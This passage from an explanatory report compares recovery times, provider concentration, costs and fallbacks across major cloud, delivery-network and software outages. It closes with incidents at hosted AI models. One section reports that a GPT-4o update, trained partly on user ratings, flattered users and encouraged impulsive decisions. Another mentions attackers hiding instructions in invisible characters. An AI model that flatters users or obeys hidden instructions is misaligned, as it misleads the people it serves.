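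Cloudflare's first recovery came before diagnosis because engineers had routed some products around the failing software. The AWS entry for first recovery refers to the service that issues temporary login credentials, which AWS restored at 1:19 AM, more than an hour before the database's address records were complete. Microsoft's engineers understood after three hours why their working servers were overloaded, but they had not yet found the July defect, so the diagnosis cell is blank.

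The times for full recovery are the least comparable. The 2017 figure covers only S3, while the 2025 AWS figure runs until the last data-warehouse customers had their databases back. Prince puts the start of Cloudflare's outage at 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline, and the table uses 11:28. ThousandEyes measured the Fastly outage from outside the company, and Medina's *Inside the Fastly Outage* puts its length at about an hour, much less than the time to Fastly's official end. These differences are all smaller than the gap between these recovery times and CrowdStrike's.

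### A fix that every site had to install

PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers of an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, released fixes for two flaws. The Korea Times' *Rush to patch software flaw that could impact 70% of websites worldwide* (2026) reports an FBI warning that attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on a site's server. The fixes were available as soon as the public learned of the flaws, and almost all the remaining work was getting them onto servers.

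The Foundation doesn't run those servers, so it could only publish the fixes. Each site's owner or hosting company had to install them, and experts expected the work across all systems to take weeks, months or longer.

Attackers moved much faster. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by early the next day.

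Unlike a crashed Windows computer, a site without the fix kept working, though it was exposed to attack. Some owners took their sites offline because the FBI recommended doing so if a site could not be updated immediately. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and officials in Britain and Finland also reported disruption or restoration work. A site whose owner followed the FBI's advice was down for as long as the update took, so the same flaw could lead to outages of very different lengths.

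On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had seen no successful attacks. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, found attackers slower and the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected. But researchers at one security company had built a working attack in less than a day, so owners could not count on having weeks to install the fix.

The *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* from Censys, a company that scans the internet, follows the installation of the PHP fixes. It counts a server as patched on the day a scan first finds it reporting a fixed version. This can undercount patched servers, because some suppliers of server software add security fixes without changing the version number that a scan sees. PHP's developers released fixes for branches 8.2 to 8.5. Branches 8.1 and older get no official fix, so their users must move to a newer branch, which may require changes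 to the site's own programs.

Owners had been slow to update long before the October emergency. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* looked at publicly reachable sites built with WordPress, a popular website-building program that depends on PHP. More than 70% were running an outdated version of PHP, and only 14% had the latest WordPress update, although both updates are free. At their owners' usual pace, most WordPress sites would have remained exposed for a long time, but the publicity and official warnings probably made many owners act faster.

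There were also far fewer separate repairs than sites. In June 2026, Censys counted over 59 million WordPress sites at about a million internet addresses. Many of these sites probably shared a server run by a hosting company, which could update PHP once for all of them. Delivery networks could also help by blocking known attacks before they reached a site, as Cloudflare did for the React flaw in 2025. When a few companies look after many of the copies, a replicated failure can therefore be partly repaired from a few points.

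### What larger samples add

Seven well-known outages can't show what a typical outage is like. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, drawing on 1,247 news stories and public post-mortems. Most of these accounts did not disclose a cause. Upgrades, network faults and software bugs were among the most common causes disclosed. The sample is much broader than the table above, but it still favours outages that were big enough to reach the news or that an operator chose to explain.

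*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) avoided that problem by using Microsoft's internal post-mortems of 152 severe incidents in Teams. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of them, and the rest came from infrastructure, deployments and other services that Teams depended on. Engineers ended nearly 80% of the incidents without correcting any code or configuration, for example by returning to an earlier version or moving traffic to healthy machines.

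That result supports the idea that the operator of a shared service can often apply a fix soon after choosing one, because it seldom has to write new software first. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 was an exception, because engineers had to build a new update. The study covers only one service at one large company, though, and a smaller operator may have fewer spare machines to move traffic to.

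Neither study compares shared services with separately installed software. A fair comparison would need a sample of faulty updates to installed programs, including the many that owners repair in an afternoon and nobody reports. The CrowdStrike failure is famous because it was so large and so hard to repair, so it shows how bad machine-by-machine recovery can get but is weak evidence about the average case. The best-known outages of shared services were probably longer than usual too, so it is hard to say how much this bias changes the ratio of recovery times between the two groups.

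### Frequent short outages and rare long ones

A quick recovery is worth less if the service fails often. Suppose a shared service stops for three hours four times a year, while a locally installed program fails once in ten years and takes five days to repair. Both are down for an average of 12 hours a year. The table compares the length of single failures, so it can't show which arrangement has less downtime over a decade.

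Shared services fail repeatedly. Cloudflare had three serious outages between 18 November 2025 and 20 February 2026, though they did not all affect the same customers. Microsoft 365 failed in June 2026 and again in November. A complete comparison would need the frequency and length of outages and the share of users affected, for both shared services and separate installations, but the records for separate installations are scattered among the installations' owners.

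Separate installations also tend to fail at different times, because they run different versions on different machines and their owners install updates on different days. CrowdStrike's customers lost much of this protection because the company sent the same file to all of them at once. Its failure resembled Cloudflare's in November 2025 in that respect, but CrowdStrike's customers had to do most of the repair themselves. If each owner had installed the file by hand, fewer computers would have crashed, because the first complaints would have stopped others from installing it. But urgent fixes also take longer to reach everyone when owners update separately, as the PHP fixes showed.

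Owners of separate installations can also act without waiting for the operator. A company that had saved copies of its virtual servers could restore them to how they were before the CrowdStrike file arrived, and a hospital could repair its emergency department's computers before its office computers. Most Exchange Online users had no such choice in November 2026. An organisation with its own mail server could carry on because the defect did not exist in standard Windows.

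Medina found that four websites had very different experiences of the same Fastly outage, so the operator's recovery time doesn't determine how long every customer is down. A site with a second delivery network can switch to it while the first is failing. But this takes preparation and money, and it works only if the second network doesn't depend on the part that failed.

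## Dependence on a few operators

A customer can escape an outage by switching to another operator, but there are few large ones. In the third quarter of 2026, organisations worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure. AWS received 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to the research firm Synergy, cited in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three companies' combined share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. In 2026 it fell to about 61%, because AWS and Microsoft together lost slightly more share than Google gained. But the market had grown by 55% in a year, so the three companies' combined sales still rose by about half.

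Many organisations also run their own machines. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* quotes an analyst's estimate that cloud services handled 36% of all computing work in 2025, the same share as machines on organisations' own premises. If each cloud operator's share of that work matched its share of cloud spending, AWS handled about a tenth of all computing work.

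Content delivery is far more concentrated, at least by number of websites. The Internet Society's *Market Concentration* measures this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares:

index = share₁² + share₂² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and 1,000 when ten companies have equal shares. The Internet Society treats anything above 2,500 as high. Delivery networks score 6,701 across all websites and 3,653 among the 1,000 most popular. Web hosting scores only 278 across all websites, so sites keep their pages with many different companies but often deliver them through the same one. Phokeer (2025), in *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience*, reports that the delivery index for the 10,000 most visited sites rose from 2,448 in June 2021 to 3,410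 in 2025.

Most of that concentration comes from Cloudflare. WMTips' *Content Delivery Networks*, a survey of websites, gives it 73% of the sites that use a delivery network in 2026, which alone would contribute 5,329 points to the index. Cloudflare's share of revenue is much smaller. Streaming Media Blog's *An Update on the Latest CDN Industry Trends, Challenges and Market Sizing* (2026) puts its 2025 delivery revenue at about $500 million, roughly a tenth of the market, compared with $1.5 billion for Amazon and $1.25 billion for Akamai. Cloudflare carries little video, which makes up much of the traffic on other networks. A Cloudflare failure can therefore break far more websites than an Akamai failure would, though it might interrupt less video.

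### How many websites rely on one provider

In October 2016, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, which ran DNS for Twitter, Netflix and many other sites, and cut those sites off for a few hours. In *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) examined whether websites had learned from the attack. They studied how 100,000 popular sites used three outside services: DNS, content delivery, and certificate authorities, which vouch for a site's identity. A site depends critically on a provider if it would lose one of these services when that provider failed.

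The study found that 89% of the sites depended critically on at least one outside provider. For DNS alone, the figure was 85% across the whole list but only 28% among the top 100, whose owners can more easily afford a second provider or their own equipment. Critical dependence on DNS providers had risen by 4.7 percentage points since the Dyn attack, although it had fallen slightly among the top 100. The study did not check which files a page needed to work, so some of the sites it counted as critically dependent on a delivery network might lose only a few pictures if that network failed.

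*Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) covers the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries. Cloudflare delivered more of these sites than any other company in every country except Japan, where Amazon led. Cloudflare's share was 60% in Thailand and 29% in the United States. Between May 2023 and May 2025, its share rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and in Brazil it rose from 36% to 46%.

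Habib and colleagues recorded which company delivered each site's main page, but not whether the site had a backup provider. Other surveys suggest that few sites have one. WMTips found that 85.9% of sites with a delivery network used only one. *Consolidation in Internet Infrastructure*, from the AquaLab research group at Northwestern University, reports that the typical government site likewise has just one provider for DNS.

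### Suppliers of suppliers

A firm that doesn't use an operator directly can still go offline when that operator fails, if one of the firm's suppliers uses it. Pinterest was not a Dyn customer in 2016, but it delivered its pages through Fastly, and Fastly used Dyn for DNS. When Dyn failed, people couldn't reach Pinterest.

Indirect dependence can make a small company important. Kashaf and colleagues calculated that DNSMadeEasy, a DNS provider, was directly critical to only 1% of the sites. But DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, also relied on it, which raised the share to 25%. The higher figure probably overstates the danger, because many browsers open a page even if they can't complete a certificate check.

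A service that runs on several clouds can still depend on a single operator. Downdetector, a site where people report outages, runs in several regions and on several companies' clouds so that it can keep working when one fails. It still went down with Cloudflare in November 2025 because it used Cloudflare for DNS, content delivery and bot protection, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Downdetector and the real cost of no upstream dependencies*.

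The chance of depending on a particular operator rises quickly with the number of suppliers. Suppose a hospital keeps its records on its own machines but needs five outside suppliers for services such as laboratory results and staff messages. If each supplier independently has a 30% chance of relying on a certain operator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The hospital can ask its suppliers, but they may not know what their own suppliers use, and the answers change. Stuff (2026) reports that US federal guidance now stresses listing cloud dependencies and relying less on any single provider.

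### One hundred firms, apart or together

Suppose 100 firms run their own systems, and each firm is down for eight hours a year, never at the same time as another. They then all move to one operator, which is down for four hours a year.

| | Separate systems | One operator |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime per firm | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Total firm-hours lost | 800 | 400 |
| Hours in the year with any firm down | 800 | 4 |
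| Most firms down at once | 1 | 100 |

Every firm has half as much downtime as before, but now they all fail together. In practice, separate failures would sometimes overlap. If they came at random, two or more firms would be down together for about 34 hours a year, and three or more for about one hour, but all 100 would practically never fail at once.

Whether the move is an improvement depends on what people do when a firm is down. If they wait, as they might for a payslip or an archived document, the harm is roughly proportional to the firm-hours lost, and the shared operator halves it. If they turn to another firm, separate failures do little harm. A shopper whose bank is down can pay with another bank's card, and an ambulance can drive to the next hospital. These alternatives disappear when every bank or hospital fails together. In this example, separate systems are better only if an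 hour of simultaneous failure harms each firm's customers more than twice as much as an hour of separate failure. That could easily be true of emergency care but probably isn't true of payslips.

Sometimes failing together is an advantage. A factory that needs ten of these firms' ordering systems to work at the same time would lose 80 hours a year to separate failures, but only four to the shared one.

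If four operators instead each served 25 firms and each was down for four hours at a different time, the total would still be 400 firm-hours, but no more than 25 firms would be down at once. This assumes that smaller operators are just as reliable. The halving in the example is also assumed.

In October 2026 a power failure at a Google data centre in London disrupted cloud services for about six hours. According to Haranas, it affected hospitals, courts and the banks HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. A customer of all three banks might have had trouble with every one.

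### What the outages cost

Most estimates of the money lost come from companies that sell insurance or models of risk. Cyence, which gave Axios (2017) its figures for the S3 outage, was a startup that modelled the cost of cyber risks. CyberCube sells risk analysis to insurers, and Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages. These companies know more than most outsiders about who depends on which operator, but large losses also help them sell their products.

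| Failure | Estimated loss | Who bore it | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | $150 million | S&P 500 companies | Cyence |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | $160 million | US financial companies | Cyence |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies | Parametrix |
| AWS, October 2025 | $500–650 million | US companies | Parametrix |
| AWS, October 2025 | $38–581 million | Insurers | CyberCube |

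The two S3 figures probably overlap, since many large financial companies are in the S&P 500, so adding them would count some losses twice. They also leave out many smaller businesses, as Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Outage that Broke the Internet Caused by Mistyped Command* points out. Axios published the figures without explaining how Cyence calculated them.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) draws on the company's live monitoring of more than 7,000 online services. Monitoring can show how long a service was down, but estimating the financial loss requires a guess about how many sales a company lost for good, since shoppers who can't order during an outage may order later.

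CyberCube, which used a model of insurers' portfolios, estimated that the AWS failure hit more than 2,000 large organisations and possibly 70,000 in all, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. The top of its range of losses is 15 times the bottom. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) gives the likely figure as about $40 million, which is close to the bottom. CyberCube expected a limited loss because AWS had recovered quickly and might reimburse some customers.

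The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* gives a second-hand figure of $5.4 billion for losses from the CrowdStrike outage. That is 8 to 11 times Parametrix's estimate for AWS. The real gap may be wider, because the CrowdStrike figure covers only Fortune 500 companies and the AWS figure covers all US companies. CrowdStrike's slower repair is one likely reason for the gap, but the two failures also hit different companies and different kinds of machine.

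Storyboard18's *Major AWS outage caused 'hundreds of billions' in financial losses* (2025) takes its widely repeated figure from the head of Catchpoint, a company that sells internet monitoring. The figure is not credible, because the world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, and losses on that scale would mean much of the world's economy had stopped for a day.

A longer failure could cost far more than any in the table. Lloyd's (2018), the London insurance market, worked with a risk modeller and estimated that an outage of at least three days at a leading cloud operator would cause $15 billion in losses across 12.4 million US organisations. It expected companies outside the 1,000 largest to bear most of the losses.

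### What customers can do while they wait

The most direct protection against a regional outage is to keep a working copy of a service in a second region. SiliconANGLE's *Nearly 5-hour Amazon Web Services outage highlights dependence on one cloud giant* (2017) quoted a database company executive who said the firms affected by the S3 outage had been vulnerable because they ran everything in one region, though she admitted that spreading the work across regions was difficult. Constellation Research's *AWS Storage Service Outage* (2017) reported that many firms decided against it because of cost and complexity.

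Part of the cost is easy to calculate. To survive the loss of one region without turning users away, a firm spread equally over several regions needs extra capacity of

extra capacity = 1 / (number of regions − 1)

To handle its normal load after losing one region, a service running in two regions needs 100% more machines than it needs on a normal day. With three regions it needs 50% more, and with five, 25% more. Adding regions reduces the number of spare machines needed, but engineers must keep more copies of the data in sync. If a region fails before its latest changes have been copied, the others will be missing a few orders or messages.

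A second region also helps only if staff can switch to it. During the AWS outage of October 2025, some written procedures for switching relied on AWS controls that were unavailable, according to Akamai, an AWS competitor. A firm can avoid this by running its service in both regions all the time, or by hosting the switching controls with another company.

Using a second operator goes further, but engineers have to build and maintain the service for two different systems. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, this makes little sense for most products. It would also be hard for everyone to switch at once. Based on market shares, Microsoft and Google would need about 74% more capacity if all of AWS's customers tried to move to them.

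#### A second delivery network

During the Fastly outage of 2021, several large sites had the chance to use other delivery networks, and Medina tracked four of these sites from outside. Amazon's shop normally divided its visitors among Fastly and two other networks. By 10:16 UTC, less than half an hour into the outage, it had stopped sending them to Fastly. But its pages still used some parts from Fastly, and didn't load properly for most of the affected users until about 10:40. eBay had a similar problem because its main page, delivered through Akamai, needed files from Fastly.

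The New York Times had no second network, so at about 10:30 its staff began sending readers directly to its own servers in Google's cloud. By 10:40 nearly all readers could open the site. Medina puts Fastly's recovery at about 10:50, so the switch saved most readers about 10 to 20 minutes of an hour-long outage. Acting sooner might have saved more, but any such switch takes time to reach readers because internet providers and readers' computers keep old DNS answers for a while. Reddit made no switch that Medina could see and was down until Fastly recovered.

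Sending readers straight to a site's own servers is cheap, but those servers must suddenly handle all the traffic that the network used to absorb, without its protection from attacks. A second network can keep that protection in place if the site's staff maintain the same security rules on both networks.

Streaming Media Blog reports that some large video services with four to six delivery networks have cut back to two or three, and said openly that they saw no advantage in using more. They also have fewer networks to choose from, because Edgio went bankrupt, StackPath closed and Lumen left the business.

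#### Paper, cash and insurance

Offline procedures need no second operator. A clinic can register patients on paper, and a shop can take cash. They work whatever has failed, including a service the organisation did not know it depended on. However, they are slow, staff forget them without practice, and someone must type in the paper records afterwards. If a clinic registers 60 patients an hour by computer and 20 on paper, a four-hour outage leaves it 160 registrations behind, with 80 paper forms to type in.

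Some work can't practically be done on paper. On 16 November 2026, United Airlines delayed flights because pilots couldn't get the final weights of their aircraft, which the airline needed before a plane could leave. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists this as one of six outages.

Insurance can replace some of the lost money but doesn't restore the service. Parametrix's policies for AWS's Northern Virginia region typically pay only after a waiting period of three hours or more, though some start after one, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*. A company that needed only AWS's database in October 2025 could connect again after 2 hours and 52 minutes, so it might have received nothing under a three-hour policy. Small firms in particular also have little power to negotiate better contract terms with an operator like AWS, according to Coyer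 and Alafriz (2025) in *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*.

### Drone strikes on data centres

In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, further damage from the water used to put out fires. Haranas reports that drones disrupted AWS sites in the region again a few weeks later.

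No rollback or kill switch could help, because the software was not at fault. AWS had to repair buildings and replace equipment in a war zone, and nobody could promise that the repairs would last. Each customer had to move its own work to other Amazon data centres, much as the owners of crashed computers had to fix their own machines after the CrowdStrike update.

A customer with an up-to-date copy in another part of the world could switch to it. A customer that had spread its servers over several data centres in the same region had prepared for a fire or a power cut at one site, but an attacker can hit several sites. Moving data abroad can be difficult for a bank or a government office if the law requires it to keep its data in the country.

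### The case for large operators and the case against them

The best argument for relying on large operators is that most organisations would run their systems worse themselves. CircleID, an internet industry site, observes that scanning the internet for weak targets now takes so few resources that local associations and personal projects face much the same hostile traffic as big companies. A club with a volunteer webmaster can't employ a security team, but it can share Cloudflare's. Sharing is also cheaper. Seventeen days after the S3 outage, Fortune's *U.S. Financial Firms Have Saved Billions by Embracing Shared Cloud Services* (2017) found that banks had largely stopped treating outages as a reason to avoid the cloud.

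Organisations that run their own systems still have outages. Kerravala's list includes one at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November 2026, which the bank blamed on a software bug in its on-premises hardware. Customers couldn't log in or move money for much of the day. Kerravala concluded from that week that organisations should plan for the loss of a whole service, wherever it runs.

Phokeer, who works at the Internet Society, accepts that large operators greatly improve speed and security, and he doesn't want websites to abandon them. He objects that one company's mistake can now affect banks, hospitals and government services at the same time. He thinks combining DNS, delivery and security in one product makes this worse, because a fault in one part can spread to the others. His remedies include more local providers and a way for browsers to reach a site's own servers when its delivery network fails.

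Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, raises a different objection, that customers have no real choice. After the AWS outage took Signal down in October 2025, she said Signal had to use a major cloud company because "3-4 players" own practically everything it needs, according to TechYes' *Cloudflare outage wake up call websites*. A customer in that position can't repair the service or easily leave an operator that repairs it badly.

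Hardly anyone proposes that small organisations go back to running everything themselves, and they benefit a lot from one fast repair by experts. These positions differ mostly on essential services, whose users have no alternative when all the providers fail together. The case for paying for a separate fallback is strong for those services, even if the shared operator is more reliable than anything a hospital or bank could build.

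### Financial rules on critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks in the European Union to keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they rely too much on one, and plan how to leave any that supports a critical function. These exit plans are meant for an orderly move over months, so they would be of little use in a six-hour outage.

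The act also lets EU supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they published their first list of 19, which included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Cloudflare, whose network failed on the day the list came out, was not on it. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier.

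British rules took effect in the same month as the EU's, but they bind only the suppliers that the Treasury designates. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the financial regulators. In January 2026 the Treasury had still not designated any, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to do so by the end of the year.

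## Outages and faulty updates in hosted AI models

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has more than 300,000 business customers, and about 950 million people use Google's Gemini each month, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). Claude and Gemini are hosted models, which run on servers their developers choose and which people use over the network. A hosted model can fail with error messages, like any other shared service. It can also keep answering at normal speed while its answers get worse, and the operator may then need weeks to find the fault.

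### What the operator can change

When someone sends a question to a hosted model, the operator's systems check the person's account and may filter the question for forbidden content. They add a system prompt, which contains instructions for how the model should behave in every conversation. The model then calculates an answer using its weights, the numbers set during training, and may use connected tools such as web search. Another filter may check the answer before the user sees it. The operator can intervene at any of these points.

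| What the operator changes | What this can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Account access | Abuse or overload by particular customers | Bad answers to everyone else |
| Connected tools | Faults in one tool | Anything the model writes without that tool |
| Filters | Content that a filter can recognise | The quality of the answers that pass |
| Standing instructions | Tone, length and similar habits | Missing skills, and habits too strong for instructions |
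| Model version | Faults that came with the latest update | Faults in the older version or in the servers |
| Retraining | Deeper habits and gaps in knowledge | Anything urgent |

The table lists repairs roughly from fastest to slowest. Blocking an account or turning off a tool usually takes only a change of settings, and changing standing instructions only means editing text. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes several quick repairs of this kind at Microsoft. When a malicious user got around a limit on request size, engineers blocked that user and then enforced the limit for everyone. When a single customer's requests overloaded a service, they slowed that customer's requests. They also began stripping out characters that people can't see but a model can read, because an attacker could use them to hide instructions.

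Restoring an older model takes longer, because the servers have to load different weights while the service keeps running. AI models need expensive, specialised chips, and ThousandEyes, quoted by CRN, points out that operators can't add them as quickly as ordinary web servers. Suppose an operator has 10% more machines than it needs, and each batch takes two hours to load the old model and pass its checks. The operator can switch only about a tenth of the machines at a time, so the rollback takes about 20 hours.

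Retraining is slower still. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year. For each update, it tested many small adjustments separately, combined them and evaluated the result.

Many faults arise in the software that runs the model or routes requests, rather than in the model's weights. Engineers can often undo them as they would reverse a bad setting at a content delivery network.

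### Monitoring software that locked engineers out

On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software caused an outage at OpenAI, according to the company's report *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*. OpenAI ran its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Engineers had installed the software to make the clusters more reliable, but it caused every machine to send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane. The control plane failed in most of the large clusters.

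Models can run without constant access to the control plane, but OpenAI's programs used it to look up one another's addresses. They could use stored addresses for up to 20 minutes. As these expired, the programs lost contact with each other, and their new lookups added to the load.

| Pacific time | Event | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 2:51 PM | Engineers' change starts to reach the clusters | 25 min before |
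| 3:13 PM | Alerts notify engineers | 3 min before |
| 3:16 PM | Users first notice problems, and engineers find the cause | 0 |
| 3:20 PM | The change reaches the last clusters | 4 min |
| 3:40 PM | The outage is at its worst | 24 min |
| 4:36 PM | First cluster recovers | 1 h 20 min |
| 5:45 PM | ChatGPT is mostly working again | 2 h 29 min |
| 7:38 PM | Everything has recovered | 4 h 22 min |

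A test on a smaller cluster had shown no problem, and simple arithmetic explains why. The cost of each machine's requests grew with the size of the cluster, so the total load grew with the square of the number of machines:

load on the control plane ∝ machines × machines

A live cluster with 40 times as many machines as the test cluster would therefore have put 1,600 times the load on its control plane. The stored addresses also hid the damage during the rollout, because OpenAI was monitoring whether its services worked, and they did until the addresses expired.

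Diagnosis caused no delay that users would have noticed. Engineers only had to remove the monitoring software, but for that they needed the control plane, which was overloaded and not responding. They tried three things at once to regain access. They made clusters smaller, because halving the number of machines cuts the load to a quarter. They also blocked network access to the control plane to keep out new requests, and gave it more computing power. Together these measures restored their access, and clusters began to recover as soon as the engineers removed the software. Some clusters then had trouble again because many programs were downloading what they needed at the same time.

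Like Facebook in 2021, OpenAI knew the cause of its outage and had a simple remedy, but had no way to apply it. OpenAI promised to build emergency access to the control plane and to let its services run for longer without the control plane.

### An update that flattered its users

Outages like this are easy to notice. When a request fails, the program that sent it receives an error code, such as 500 for a server fault, and monitoring software that counts these codes can raise an alarm within a minute. Counting error codes doesn't detect a model's badly judged answers, because they arrive with a success code.

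On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. After watching feedback for two days, OpenAI decided on Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and started a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

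Cloudflare's good file took six minutes to reach its network in November 2025, so this rollback took about 240 times as long. In the meantime, the instructions could make the model less eager to please within hours, but the tendency was in the weights, so only a different version could remove it. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, such as more recent information.

The fault came from the last phase of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

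The update had also passed a test much like a staged rollout. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and those who tried it liked it. Cloudflare's rollout checks count failed requests, but OpenAI measured whether users were pleased, and the fault made them more pleased. A slower rollout with the same measurement would have made the update look even safer.

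Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company gave users' ratings more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It added a sycophancy test and said that behaviour problems could now block a release. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly. Users who noticed a change therefore had little to connect it with, which probably made it harder to report.

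### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic's engineers had a harder task than OpenAI's, who had one release to suspect. In August and September 2025, three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers can reach it through Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. An operator can therefore have several places to repair instead of one, each with its own software and faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers attributed much of the difficulty to the use of three kinds of chip.

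Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives most of the dates in the table, and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* adds the dates for Google's and Amazon's services.

| Bug | Onset | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Corrected 4 September; finished on Vertex AI 16 September, on Bedrock 18 September |
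| Wrong settings corrupted answers | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug dropped likely words | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. Once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others got no bad answers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong place.

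The second bug affected only Google's chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into program code.

The third bug also arose on Google's chips. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking from the most likely. Claude's software did some of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, a program that prepares code for the chip, converted some of the steps to 32-bit arithmetic to make them faster. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the list. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the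 most likely tokens. Whether this bug appeared depended on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic eventually stopped using the shortcut, which made answers slightly slower.

Running on several platforms delayed the repair but also limited the damage. The second and third bugs never reached Bedrock or Vertex AI. The first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and almost none on Vertex AI. Anthropic's correction took another two weeks to reach every Bedrock customer. Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), gives 17 September as the date the incident was resolved, a day before the date FAUN.dev gives for the last repair.

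### Why tests missed the bad answers

Complaints about Claude rose sharply on 29 August, 24 days after the first bug appeared. Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September. Its own tests had not shown the decline in quality, and it thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Small faults are hard to see in a test score. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a test has 1,000 questions. The score then varies by chance, with a standard error of

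√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers lowers its score by about 0.6 points, even if every misrouted request gets a wrong answer. That is well within the normal variation, and engineers would need about 16,000 questions to distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by almost 13 points, which would be obvious. But if the wrong servers only lowered accuracy to 70%, the score would fall by just 1.6 points at the same 16%. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the real effect may have been closer to 1.6 points.

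Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. At first, nobody connected the complaints with the traffic change of 29 August, which looked routine. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers; tests run elsewhere could not have found a routing fault.

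Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. This time the problems were in the software around the model, and the model itself and the service that runs it were unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Users preferred better answers, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
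- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when someone returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
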